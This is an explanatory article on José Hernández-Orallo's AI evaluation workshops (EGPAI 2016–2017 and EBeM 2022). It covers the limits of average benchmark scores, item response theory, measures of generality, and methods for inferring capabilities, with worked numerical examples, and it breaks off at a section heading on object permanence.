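# José Hernández-Orallo's workshops on AI evaluation: Evaluating General-Purpose AI (2016–2017) and AI Evaluation Beyond Metrics (2022)

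## Hernández-Orallo and the problem with average scores

José Hernández-Orallo is a computer scientist who studies how to measure what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. He is Director of Research at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge and a professor, on partial leave, at the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV), according to *José Hernández-Orallo*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA). His book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), on evaluating natural and artificial intelligence together, won a PROSE Award from the Association of American Publishers in 2018. In July 2026, as UPV announced in *European AI Law* (2026), he joined the 60-member scientific committee that advises the European Union's AI Office on general-purpose AI models and their risks.

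The many workshops he co-organised between 2016 and 2022, several of them on AI safety, include these three, each attached to a large AI conference:

- Evaluating General-Purpose AI (EGPAI), first edition, in The Hague in August 2016, at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI). The conference kept 29 and 30 August for workshops, according to Dignum (2015), in *Call for workshop proposals at ECAI2016*. He was a co-organiser.
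- EGPAI, second edition, in Melbourne on 20 August 2017, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The EGPAI call for papers has him on an organising committee of five.
- AI Evaluation Beyond Metrics (EBeM), in Vienna on 24 July 2022, at a joint edition of the two conferences. He was a co-organiser, and he edited the *Proceedings of the Workshop on AI Evaluation Beyond Metrics* (2022) with Lucy Cheke and seven others.

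EGPAI was about testing systems meant for many tasks, some of them unknown in advance. EBeM dealt directly with the problems of average scores. Both workshops grew out of a worry about what AI researchers actually learn when they test a system.

Usually they run it on a benchmark, which is a collection of test cases with a rule for marking them. Each test case is an instance: one exam question, one photograph to label, one level of a video game. Somebody then combines the marks into an aggregate score, nearly always an average. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, gives the general formula, which with slightly changed letters reads

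average = Σ w(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

Here π is the system and μ is an instance. R(π, μ) is the system's result on that instance, and E is the expected value, used because many systems do not always give the same answer. The weight w(μ) sets how much the instance counts, and the weights add up to 1. The sum covers every instance in the benchmark.

That formula depends on two choices, the unit of R and the weights w. If results on one instance run from 0 to 1 and on another from 0 to 10,000, the second dominates the average. Machine-learning researchers often pick 10 or 20 datasets from a public repository and report their method's results on those, which amounts to choosing the weights themselves. Hernández-Orallo points out that a team that picks its own instances may be reporting something close to its best case as an average.

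Even an honestly reported average has limited use. In the workshop slides *Metrics and Measurement Methods*, Hernández-Orallo (2021) explains that it predicts the result on a new task only if the task comes from the same distribution as the old ones and the conditions of use stay the same. He adds, "But this is almost never the case!"

### Tasks and abilities

He had made the longer argument in a 2016 survey in *Artificial Intelligence Review*, "Evaluation in artificial intelligence: from task-oriented to ability-oriented measurement". The survey grew out of the 2014 text, which he wrote for a summer-school lecture. It distinguishes task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does a given task, from ability-oriented evaluation, which is meant to identify the ability that explains the system's results.

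Hernández-Orallo traces the split to two old definitions of AI. Marvin Minsky defined it as the science of getting machines to do things that would require intelligence if people did them. On that view, an evaluation only has to check whether the machine does the task. John McCarthy defined AI as the making of intelligent machines, and completing a list of tasks doesn't show that a machine is intelligent. Hernández-Orallo illustrates the difference with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. He thinks it fair to say that the research team beat Kasparov, with the help of a powerful computer.

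Hernández-Orallo defines an ability as a property of an individual that allows it to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. An ability can be necessary for a task but not sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving well. Tasks are instruments that a tester can administer and mark, whereas an ability is a construct that the tester has to infer because nobody can observe it directly.

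Hernández-Orallo calls task-oriented evaluation the right approach in engineering, medicine and military devices, where people know what the system is for. He argues for evaluating abilities in systems such as household robots and personal assistants, which users will turn to jobs the designers never listed. This part of his argument still applies, since the leading systems of 2026 are of that kind. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, still uses his distinction and warns that task-level testing can reward isolated successes and miss the competence that lets a system cope with change.

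The survey's forerunner reports a result that complicates the obvious way to test abilities, which is to use psychologists' existing tests. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that took IQ tests. It recognised the type of question and switched to a routine written for that type, a trick known as the "big switch". Over twelve tests it averaged 96.27, close to the human norm of 100, with individual scores from 59 to 112.5, but Sanghi and Dowe said plainly that it was not intelligent.

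So a test that claims to measure an ability can fail in the same way as any other benchmark. Psychologists worked out which questions test which abilities by studying humans, and a machine may reach the same answers in a different way. The test then lacks construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Hernández-Orallo acknowledged that ability-oriented evaluation was at a very early stage in AI, and that some of the proposals he was surveying might "even go in the wrong direction".

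### Three repairs for three faults

"Average scores are bad" bundles together several complaints, and they call for different repairs.

The simplest complaint is that averaging loses the information about which instances the system failed. Instance-level evaluation records and analyses the result on every instance. Hernández-Orallo asked for this in 2021, writing "No more aggregated results only, please!" With the full table, another researcher can recompute the average with different weights, or notice that the failures cluster on questions containing a negation. The approach also takes little extra work, because the testers had the table before they averaged it.

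A full table still describes only the test that produced it. Capability-oriented evaluation tries to infer lasting properties of the system from its pattern of successes and failures. ("Capability" is the word he came to use for what the survey called an ability.) In the procedure his slides sketch, evaluators profile the system's capabilities and the demands of a new problem, then use both profiles to estimate the result. The alternative is a habit he calls "challenge-solve-and-replace", in which researchers solve a benchmark and replace it with a harder one, as when SuperGLUE replaced the language benchmark GLUE. Scores on the old and new tests share no scale, so they give little indication of how far systems have progressed.

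The remaining fault appears when the subjects being compared differ in kind. A written exam excludes small children and every other species because they cannot read the instructions. A chess rating depends on who the opponents were. Cross-system evaluation aims to put machines, humans and other animals on a common scale. In *Measuring (machine) intelligence universally*, Hernández-Orallo calls the wider project universal psychometrics and includes collectives and hybrids, such as machine-enhanced humans. The tester may change the interface, because a dolphin and a bonobo cannot use the same apparatus, provided the items stay equally difficult. Cross-system evaluation is by far the most ambitious of the three repairs, and it depends on knowing how difficult an item is for each kind of subject.

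### Item response theory

The standard tool for estimating difficulty is item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing. These models estimate both the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates from the same table of results. Testers call an instance an "item".

Start with a table that has a row for each system and a column for each item, with a 1 for every success and a 0 for every failure. Suppose that behind the table each system has a single number for its ability, and each item has two numbers of its own. The two-parameter model then gives the chance of success as

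p = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- p is the probability that the system gets the item right.
- θ (theta) is the ability of the system.
- b is the difficulty of the item, on the same scale as θ.
- a is the discrimination of the item: how sharply it separates the more able from the less able.
- exp is the exponential function, which together with the rest of the formula keeps p between 0 and 1.

When ability θ equals difficulty b, θ − b is zero, exp(0) is 1, and p is one half, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a system has an even chance of passing it. p approaches 1 as ability rises above b and 0 as it falls below. Discrimination, a, sets how steeply p rises, with a slope of a/4 at the midpoint. An item with a large a separates systems very well if their abilities are near its difficulty, but hardly at all if they are far above it, where nearly all pass, or far below it, where nearly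 all fail.

The values of θ, a and b are unknown at first, so a fitting procedure looks for those that make the observed table of successes and failures most probable. Hernández-Orallo gives a version with a third item parameter, c, for the chance of guessing right, which matters in multiple-choice tests. Setting c to zero gives the formula above.

Suppose a system with θ = 1 attempts two items, both with a = 1. The easy item has difficulty −1, so θ − b is 2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and p is 1/1.135, or about 0.88. The hard item has difficulty 3, so θ − b is −2, exp(2) is about 7.39, and p is 1/8.39, or about 0.12. A second system succeeds half the time on each item.

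| | Easy item (b = −1) | Hard item (b = 3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system (θ = 1) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Second system | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two systems tie on a leaderboard, but anyone using them would notice the difference within a day. If nine jobs in ten are easy, the first system succeeds about 80% of the time and the second 50%. If nearly all the jobs are hard, the second system is much better.

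The model also forecasts success on items nobody has tried. On an item of difficulty 0 with the same discrimination, the first system should succeed about 73% of the time. (Later researchers trained separate models, called assessors, to make forecasts of this kind.) The model doesn't fit the second system, because an even chance on the easy item would require θ = −1, an even chance on the hard one would require θ = 3, and a system has only one θ. The second system might be guessing, or it might have some skill unrelated to what makes the second item hard. A single ability is the wrong way to describe it, which its average score doesn't show.

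The idea is older than IRT's use in AI. "From Tasks to Tests", a chapter of Hernández-Orallo's *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), opens with a passage from the psychologist Edward Thorndike. In 1927 he distinguished the "altitude" of a performance, the difficulty at which a person reaches a given success rate, from its "area", the total number of tasks done correctly. An aggregate score is an area, while the θ in the formula is the altitude at a success rate of one half.

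IRT also lets a tester choose items during the test, giving a harder one after a success and an easier one after a failure, so it takes fewer items to estimate θ precisely. Psychologists had done this for years, but none of the AI benchmarks he surveyed did.

Establishing a success rate of 0.88 on one item takes many attempts, but most benchmarks allow only one, so in practice the estimate has to pool many items of similar difficulty. Another limitation is that a single θ assumes a single ability. Hernández-Orallo's capability profiles have several, which someone must choose. His chapter for the OECD, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, proposes fourteen.

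The main problem for cross-system evaluation is that b depends on who took the test. If the table contains only humans, an item counts as difficult when humans find it difficult. Multiplying large numbers would be rated hard and recognising a face easy, although a pocket calculator can do the first and not the second.

Hernández-Orallo had tried to get round this in the 1990s by computing difficulty from the problem itself. He and Neus Minaya-Collado devised the C-test, which uses letter series like those in IQ tests. The series a, d, g, j continues with m, and has complexity 9 on a measure that depends, roughly, on how short a program can generate the series and how long that program takes to run. Other series in the test reach 14. Calculating these figures requires no test-takers, and in early experiments people did worse as the complexity rose. But the C-test resembles an IQ test, and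 a programmer can still write a routine for its type of question, however objectively difficulty is measured. By Hernández-Orallo's own account, Sanghi and Dowe's small program ended the hope of using the C-test as a general intelligence test for machines.

### Earlier meetings

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a series of workshops on performance metrics for intelligent systems in 2000. Hernández-Orallo gave a paper at the first, "On the computational measurement of intelligence factors", and was already looking for tests of separate cognitive abilities. The series mostly focused on task-oriented evaluation instead, and in the 2014 text he cites it as a good example of what that approach can do.

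In 2015 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) hosted a workshop called "Beyond the Turing Test", chaired by Gary Marcus, Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Hernández-Orallo objects that, as a measuring device, the test measures likeness to humans, gives no graded score, does not separate one ability from another and needs human judges. The three chairs then edited a special issue of *AI Magazine* on what might replace the test, published in spring 2016 with thirteen articles.

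EGPAI met that August. In *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos*, Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues (2017) describe it as the first workshop to focus on evaluating general-purpose AI. The claim depends on the words "general-purpose", since NIST's series was already sixteen years old.

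## The Evaluating General-Purpose AI workshops of 2016 and 2017

By 2016, new tests for AI were appearing faster than researchers could decide how to use them. A common choice had been the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of games for the Atari 2600 console. By the end of that year, researchers could also use OpenAI Gym, which ranged from simulated robots to board games; Microsoft's Malmo, for building tasks inside Minecraft; DeepMind Lab, with 3D mazes and laser tag; and OpenAI Universe, which had 1,000 environments.

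Most of these platforms use the standard reinforcement learning set-up, in which a program repeatedly receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward. Almost any task fits this format, so adding one is easy. Deciding which tasks belong in a test of general ability and how much each should count is much harder, and the platforms came with no principle for that. In their *AI Magazine* report, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the result "an unstructured collection of tasks" and liken it to the early years of psychometrics, before psychologists had brought some order to their own tests.

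### Two meetings and a competition

The first EGPAI workshop took place on 30 August 2016. Hernández-Orallo edited its proceedings with Christos Dimitrakakis, Claes Strannegård and Kristinn Thórisson. He organised the 2017 edition with Strannegård, Thórisson, Nader Chmait and Fernando Martínez-Plumed, a colleague in Valencia. The 2017 programme committee included builders of the new platforms, such as Katja Hofmann of Microsoft, who worked on Malmo.

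Both workshops invited papers on whether existing benchmarks could serve as a common basis for comparing many kinds of system, and whether a theory of tasks or of cognitive abilities could make the comparison more direct. Another topic was the effect of specialisation on how quickly an agent (any program that acts in an environment) learns. The 2016 call referred to approaching optimal performance, but the 2017 call changed this to "acceptable performance", a fairer standard for a generalist.

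The 2017 edition had a special track for the General AI Challenge, a competition run by the Prague company GoodAI. Entrants could submit two to four pages on their approach and the obstacles they had met. *General AI Challenge Round One* (Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues, 2017) describes the first round, which was about gradual learning, the reuse of old knowledge to learn new things faster. An agent works through a curriculum of increasingly complex tasks. Once it has given enough right answers in a row on one instance, the environment moves it on, so it gains nothing by perfecting a skill it already has. The winner is the agent that finishes an unseen curriculum in the fewest steps, within 24 hours.

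GoodAI's team added two conditions. An agent that has learned tasks 1 and 2 should need fewer steps to learn task 3 than the same agent starting fresh. After learning task 3, it should still perform task 2 at roughly its old speed. The second condition addresses catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of many learning systems to lose old skills when they acquire new ones. Feyereisl and colleagues concede that passing the first condition is evidence of gradual learning but doesn't guarantee it.

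The 2016 workshop had modest results, mainly a list of problems: how tasks relate to one another, what makes a task difficult, and how much depends on the way the tester presents observations, rewards and penalties. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also mention some comparisons of how general various algorithms were. Speakers at a separate workshop on machine intelligence, held at the NIPS conference that December, agreed that testers should use tasks the system had not encountered in training, but disagreed on whether to define those tasks from first principles or take them from humans and other animals.

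### What "all tasks" means

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues object to the old view that general intelligence means doing relatively well in all possible tasks, arguing that "all tasks" is meaningless without a probability distribution. An average over infinitely many tasks needs weights, and the weights can determine who scores highest.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to weight each task by the brevity of its description. In the notation used above for averages, their measure is

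Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · R(π, μ)

Here μ is a whole task, R is the expected result on it, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, with each extra bit halving the task's weight.

Hernández-Orallo sorts the tasks by difficulty first. His proposal can take the form

Ψ(π) = Σ w(h) · [Σ p(μ | h) · R(π, μ)]

where h is a task's difficulty, meaning the complexity of its simplest solution. The outer sum runs over levels of difficulty, and w(h) is the weight of a level. The inner sum runs over the tasks at that level, and p(μ | h) is each task's share. He also wants varied solutions at every level, so that an agent can't sweep a level with a single trick.

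The two measures differ because a task can be short to describe but hard to solve. The rules of Go fit on a page, but researchers took decades to develop programs that played it well. A video game with elaborate scenery takes far longer to describe, even if a player can win by holding down one key.

Suppose there are only four games, and the tester gives the three levels of difficulty equal weight. A 1 means the agent wins the game.

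| Game | K | Weight by brevity | h | Weight by difficulty | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/8 | 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | | | 0.63 by brevity, 0.50 by difficulty | 0.50 by brevity, 0.67 by difficulty |

Agent A wins under Legg and Hutter's weighting because it can play one hard game with a very short description. Agent B, which can play everything except that game, wins under Hernández-Orallo's weighting and is closer to what most people mean by "general".

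But the tester still has to choose w. With a weight of 0.6 on the hardest level and 0.2 on each of the others, A is ahead again, by 0.7 to 0.4. Hernández-Orallo's approach therefore keeps the arbitrary choice but turns it into one that people can discuss, since "how much should hard tasks count?" has a plain meaning. It also guards better against padding. If somebody adds a hundred recoloured copies of game 3, each copy adds weight under the brevity rule, but under the difficulty rule they can all share game 3's sixth because they have the same solution.

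Both measures are hard to use. No algorithm can compute K in general, and finding the simplest program that plays an Atari game well would require searching an enormous number of programs.

Another option mentioned in the *AI Magazine* report is to draw on the tasks that humans and other animals face every day. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which Hernández-Orallo later co-wrote, applies a similar idea to games. It proposes sampling from all the games that people would design for one another, according to how likely people are to create and spread them. It explicitly rejects distributions like Legg and Hutter's, where most of the weight falls on games that nobody would build or enjoy.

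In practice, Ying and colleagues started from the App Store's top 100 games in each of five categories and 15 countries, plus 500 independent games from Steam. They kept popular, highly rated games and used a language model to screen out those that take too long or need special knowledge, as poker does. Another model rewrote 100 of the remaining games as small browser games, which the researchers played and corrected. The weights therefore now depend on the market and on what is convenient for the tester. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the collection covers only casual digital games, a small part of what they want to sample.

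They compared 106 people with seven models of the time, including GPT-5.2. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score, as a geometric mean over the 100 games. These models are now out of date, and the average is a poor guide to their scores on individual games. The models made no progress on 30–40% of the games and scored 10–30% of the human level on most of the others. For example, a model that scored 25% on 65 games and the minimum of 1% on the other 35 would have a geometric mean of about 8%, although it scored 8% on none of them. The researchers therefore also rated how much each game demands of seven capabilities, and found the models weakest on games that demand memory, planning or working out unfamiliar rules.

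### Learning, and tests made for humans

At the 2016 workshop, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues questioned whether better sampling would be enough. *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* argues that most tests since Turing's measure a system at a single moment. A general-purpose system will meet tasks that its designers did not foresee, so it has to learn. A single measurement cannot show how fast it learns, what it retains, or whether learning one thing helps it with another.

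They suggest several ways to measure this. For instance, a tester can check whether practice at X helps with Y by giving two copies of an agent the same total training time. One copy trains only on Y, and the other trains on X first and then on Y. If X is recognising letters and Y is reading, the second copy may well do better. Performance on Y can also fall if what the agent learned from X interferes.

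Bieger and colleagues also think that human tests transfer badly to machines, because testers can't assume that machines share a common design. Even getting a system to take the test is a problem, just as a child left alone with a multiple-choice IQ test might tick the boxes to make a pretty pattern. The researchers consider it futile to look for one standard set of tests and call instead for a theory of tasks, which they admit they don't have. Such a theory would let testers build tasks to specification, make them harder in a controlled way, and determine how much two tasks differ.

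Testers can use psychometric methods such as IRT without a theory of tasks, which is a great advantage while nobody has one. They can also address part of the objection about learning by re-estimating an agent's ability after every hour of training. But these methods don't explain why an item is difficult, and testers can't use them to predict the difficulty of a kind of task that nobody has attempted.

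The two camps had some common ground. Bieger and Thórisson co-wrote the *AI Magazine* report, which lists both task theory and IRT as ways to analyse the space of tasks. Their team also cites a 2015 article that Hernández-Orallo co-wrote to support its doubts about human tests.

His own work on IQ tests gave them more support. The 2017 version of *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, reviewed about thirty programs that solve such problems, from Thomas Evans's ANALOGY in the 1960s to Spaun, a simulated brain with 2.5 million neurons. About half of the programs dated from 2011 or later. A two-page summary of the review had appeared at EGPAI in 2016.

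The tests seem to measure mostly these machines' skill at one kind of puzzle. Very few of the programs handle more than one kind of test, and many have much of the solution built in. Psychologists find a person's result on number series informative because someone who does well at them will probably do well at other reasoning problems too. The same inference doesn't hold for a program that can only do number series.

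The reviewers would keep the tests, but they want a large variety of problems, to defeat the "big switch" that Sanghi and Dowe had used, and software that keeps generating new ones. They also cite studies that attribute a problem's difficulty to the size of a pattern or the load on working memory. A tester could apply such measures to any test-taker, so they are a small part of the theory that Bieger and colleagues wanted. The five reviewers acknowledge that they may disagree about how useful IQ tests are for evaluating AI.

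The complaint about snapshots still applies to AI GameStore, which is meant to measure how well machines learn to play. So far, each episode lasts two minutes of game time, and any learning has to happen within that time.

### Item response theory with machines as test-takers

*Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, by Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, won a best paper award at ECAI in 2016, according to *Publications*, Martínez-Plumed's list of his work. The study applied item response theory (IRT) to machine learning using 128 classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. The researchers added seven artificial classifiers, including one that is always right, one that is always wrong and three that guess.

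One of their datasets was a toy example with 200 points, 10% of which they had deliberately corrupted. The fitted model gave 20 points a negative discrimination, and these were exactly the corrupted ones. Negative discrimination means that more able classifiers are less likely to get the item right, as one would expect if the official answer is wrong. So IRT can find faulty questions in a benchmark without anyone rereading them, which an average score cannot do.

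The faulty items also made the classifier that is always right score as less able than many real ones, because it agreed with the wrong labels too. When the researchers removed the items with negative discrimination, it moved to the top. But in real data, such as the 270 heart-disease cases they also used, nobody knows which labels are wrong. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge that some of the removed items may be correctly labelled but unusual patients, and they leave open whether to remove them. In medicine, testers should be especially reluctant to discard cases on which the best methods fail.

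The heart data also show that average accuracy can hide poor performance on hard cases. A nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a case by looking at the most similar known ones, had a respectable overall accuracy of 93%. It was the best method on cases of low and medium difficulty but the second-worst on the hardest.

At the second EGPAI, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo presented an IRT study of Atari games, which *Publications* lists among the 2017 workshop papers. They extended it in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), where they collected the results of about 40 learning techniques on 49 Atari games and counted a result as a success if it matched or beat the human score. They also used the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, in which 23 programs played 49 games with five levels each and five attempts per level, for a total of 28,175 trials.

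The analysis excluded eight Atari games, seven that no technique passed and one that every technique passed, because item response theory (IRT) can't fit a curve to a constant result. Of the other 41 games, 37 had positive discrimination. Tennis was the most difficult and had slightly negative discrimination, perhaps because a program can avoid heavy losses by never serving.

The new idea was a measure of generality. A pocket calculator that fails on numbers too long for its display is still a general multiplier. One that multiplies only even numbers is not. A general agent, then, should succeed consistently up to some level of difficulty and fail beyond it, whatever the kind of task. The formula is

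γ = 1 / Σ σ(h)²

where σ(h) is the standard deviation of the agent's results on tasks of difficulty h, and the sum runs over the levels of difficulty. Take two levels. One agent passes all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones. Another passes half of each. Both average 0.5, and the overall variance of their results is the same, 0.25. Within each level, however, the first agent's variance is 0, so its γ is infinite, while the second agent's is 0.25, so its γ is 1/(0.25 + 0.25), or 2.

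The formula is looser than the idea behind it, because it also gives infinite γ to an agent that fails every task and to one that fails every easy task but passes every hard one. The value of γ makes sense only alongside a measure of ability.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo concluded that progress on the two benchmarks had not significantly reduced generality, which they estimated from the steepness of each program's success curve. The correlation between ability and generality was only −0.16 for Atari and −0.03 for the competition. In both benchmarks the more able programs did have more uneven results overall, which could suggest progress through specialisation. The correlation between ability and regularity, the inverse of the overall variance, was −0.68 for Atari and −0.84 for the competition.

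This evidence is weak because they wanted at least ten items in each band of difficulty, and 41 Atari games allow only about four bands. A modest loss of generality could easily go unnoticed. The ability estimates ranked the programs almost exactly as their average scores did, so IRT wasn't needed for the ranking alone. IRT did add information about the games and the pattern of each program's failures. Their journal version, *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks* (2020), keeps all four measures: difficulty and discrimination for the games, and ability and generality for the programs.

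Another long-standing problem is that difficulty in IRT depends on who took the test. The two researchers point out that this affects all four numbers, so adding a new program can change the estimated ability of an old one. They suggest deriving difficulty from the tasks themselves, as Hernández-Orallo's weighting requires, but say that this would take a great deal of computation for these games.

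### After 2017

The third EGPAI merged with two workshops on the design of general AI systems to form AEGAP (Architectures and Evaluation for Generality, Autonomy and Progress in AI), which met in Stockholm in July 2018. Hernández-Orallo was one of its 17 organisers. Its call for papers again listed IRT, IQ tests and the space of tasks, and added conversational assistants, reproducibility and forecasts of AI progress. A workshop on Evaluating Progress in AI followed at ECAI on 4 September 2020 and included papers he co-wrote on tracking AI's development and on how benchmarks shape research.

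## The 2022 workshop: measuring capabilities instead of ranking scores

The EGPAI workshops dealt mostly with agents that learn and play games. By July 2022, when EBeM met in Vienna, the systems closest to general-purpose AI were language models, which produce text in response to a written request. In their *Preface for the IJCAI-22 Workshop on AI Evaluation Beyond Metrics (EBeM)*, Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and colleagues (2022) complain that people were judging these models informally and without much rigor.

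AI systems often do very well on a benchmark and then fail on other instances that should test the same capability. The workshop's nine organisers blame the way researchers build benchmarks. Most benchmarks aren't based on a theory of the capability they are meant to test, so they have little construct validity, and nobody knows whether a better score means more of the capability. Researchers still use leaderboards, which rank systems by aggregate score, to extrapolate the progress of the whole field. If scores rise quickly while the underlying capability improves slowly, leaderboards exaggerate progress, which leads to hype and then to distrust. They are also little help in forecasting what AI will be useful for. The organisers would rather measure well-defined capabilities that translate into predictable skills, and they look to psychology for methods.

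The preface contains no data, and one of its premises, that capabilities were improving only moderately, is outdated. The organisers held that view a few months before ChatGPT came out, and language models have improved enormously since. The argument about validity still holds, because a benchmark that nobody has validated can also hide progress, for instance once every system scores near the maximum.

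Psychologists helped run the workshop this time. Lucy Cheke of Cambridge and Tomer Ullman of Harvard work in psychology departments, and Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT is in a department of brain and cognitive sciences. The other organizers listed in the call for papers (EBeM, 2022) were Hernández-Orallo and Wout Schellaert of UPV; Martínez-Plumed, then at the European Commission; and Danaja Rutar, John Burden and Ryan Burnell of Cambridge.

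The workshop received 16 submissions, and the programme committee accepted 13. Ten papers appear in the proceedings; their authors chose not to publish the other three there. Only one of the ten has language models in its title, according to *EBeM@IJCAI 2022*, dblp's listing of the proceedings. Other papers covered topics as different as speech synthesis and sports analytics.

Language models got more attention in the discussions. Hernández-Orallo moderated a panel on pre-trained, generative and prompted systems. EBeM's *AI Evaluation Beyond Metrics* (2022), the workshop's home page, lists the panellists as Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI and Jo Plested of the University of New South Wales. Cheke moderated a panel on Animal-AI, a virtual environment for giving machines the kind of test psychologists give animals. The programme also had two invited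 talks and a session on evaluation for policymakers.

### Varying one concept

Odouard and Mitchell (2022), two researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, directly tested the organisers' opening complaint. In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, they reason that anyone who understands a concept can use it in many settings, so a tester should pick a concept and write many different problems that depend on it.

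Their main example is RAVEN, a collection of computer-generated puzzles modelled on an IQ test. Eight figures fill a three-by-three grid, and the solver chooses the ninth from eight candidates. People average 84%, and several neural networks had scored higher. But RAVEN's creators had made the wrong answers by altering the right one, which left a clue to the correct answer. A network that saw only the eight candidates could score over 90%.

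Odouard and Mitchell chose two networks, MRNet and SCL, that evaluate each candidate answer separately and so couldn't use the clue. They trained both on 30,000 RAVEN puzzles and tested them on 10,000 others. Then they wrote 290 new puzzles by hand, based on two concepts from the training puzzles. In "sameness" puzzles something stays constant along each row, and in "progression" puzzles something increases or decreases.

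| | RAVEN test (10,000 puzzles) | Sameness (210 puzzles) | Progression (80 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |

Guessing would give 12.5%, so the networks had learned something about both concepts, but unevenly. Both networks solved a puzzle in which the colour stays the same along each row but failed one in which the inner shape in every figure matches the outer shape.

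Odouard and Mitchell deliberately drew the new puzzles from a different distribution from the training examples, because a person who understands sameness can recognise it in a new place. A defender of the networks could object that machine learning does not guarantee accuracy on such puzzles. A more serious weakness is that Odouard and Mitchell believed the puzzles would be fairly easy for people but had not yet checked. If people's scores also dropped by 20 or 30 points, the networks' lower scores would simply mean that the new puzzles were harder.

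Odouard and Mitchell tried the same approach on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of handmade puzzles in which the solver has to draw the answer instead of choosing it. A program that had come second in an ARC competition, with about 19% on the hidden test, solved four of their 14 new puzzles about top and bottom (29%) and one of the 12 about boundaries (8%). These numbers are too small to be good evidence of a real difference, and Odouard and Mitchell present them only as an illustration.

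*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) describes a later and much larger version, ConceptARC. Moskvichev and colleagues grouped its 480 tasks by concept, with 30 in each group. They meant the tasks to be easy for humans, and this time they gave them to people recruited online.

### Finding where success falls off

Counting the variations that a system solves still produces a percentage that depends on which variations the tester wrote. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) instead tries to measure the system's level of capability. It appeared at the main conference, and five of its six authors, including Hernández-Orallo, were EBeM organisers.

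Their method starts with what people already know about the domain. Evaluators list the features that should make an instance harder, such as fog for a self-driving car, and those that should make no difference, such as the colour of an obstacle. They record these features for every instance, sort the results by them and take the point at which success drops as the system's capability. If success depends on a feature that should be irrelevant, the system isn't robust.

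Suppose two agents each make 100 attempts to reach a reward in an open arena, where only distance makes the task difficult.

| Distance to the reward | Trials | Successes, steady agent | Successes, erratic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 metres | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| 30 metres | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 metres | 30 | 2 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Both agents score 50%. The steady agent's success rate drops below 50% at 30 metres, so its capability is 30 metres, and anyone who needs something fetched from 10 metres away can rely on it. The erratic agent's success rate is the same at every distance, so something other than distance must be limiting it.

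If both agents perform as before, adding 100 easy trials at 10 metres raises the steady agent's score to 75% and leaves the erratic agent's at 50%. A leaderboard would then rank the steady agent higher, although neither agent has changed and the steady agent's capability is still 30 metres.

The fall-off resembles the curves of item response theory, but here difficulty is a distance, which stays the same whoever takes the test. This removes the problem in Hernández-Orallo's earlier work on games, though it requires knowing in advance what makes an instance hard.

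Burnell and colleagues tried the method on results from the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, a competition whose entrants built their agents without seeing the test tasks. They used 68 agents and 99 of the simplest tasks, in which the agent only has to reach a reward. They expected performance to depend on the reward's size, its distance and whether it started in front of the agent or behind it.

Two of the agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, and worse as they became smaller and more distant. Sparklemotion failed unpredictably and did much better with rewards on one side than on the other. The similarity in their success rates depended on the choice of tasks. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) used 69 tasks from the same competition, on which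 Juohmaru scored 54% and Sparklemotion 36%.

Task features also helped to predict results that Burnell and colleagues had held back. Extrapolating each agent's average gave an error of 33.6%. A model given the agent and all the task features cut this to 19.7%, and one that used only size, distance and front-or-behind position did almost as well, at 20.6%. Mean squared error, which takes account of how confident each prediction was, fell less, from 17.6% to 14.8%.

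The new measure is useful for predicting where an agent will fail, but it made little difference to how the agents ranked. Burnell and colleagues summarised each agent's capability by averaging its success over the different combinations of features, so that each combination counted once. Across the 68 agents, this average had a correlation of 0.96 with the ordinary success rate.

The competition's designers had not planned the tasks for this kind of analysis. Most rewards were between 20 and 35 units away and none were between 5 and 10, so some combinations of features have no data. Features can also interact, as when rain impairs a car only in fog and heavy traffic, but the researchers' charts show just two features at a time. Labelling the tasks also takes work, which is modest for 99 tasks but considerable for a large benchmark.

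### Object permanence in machines and children

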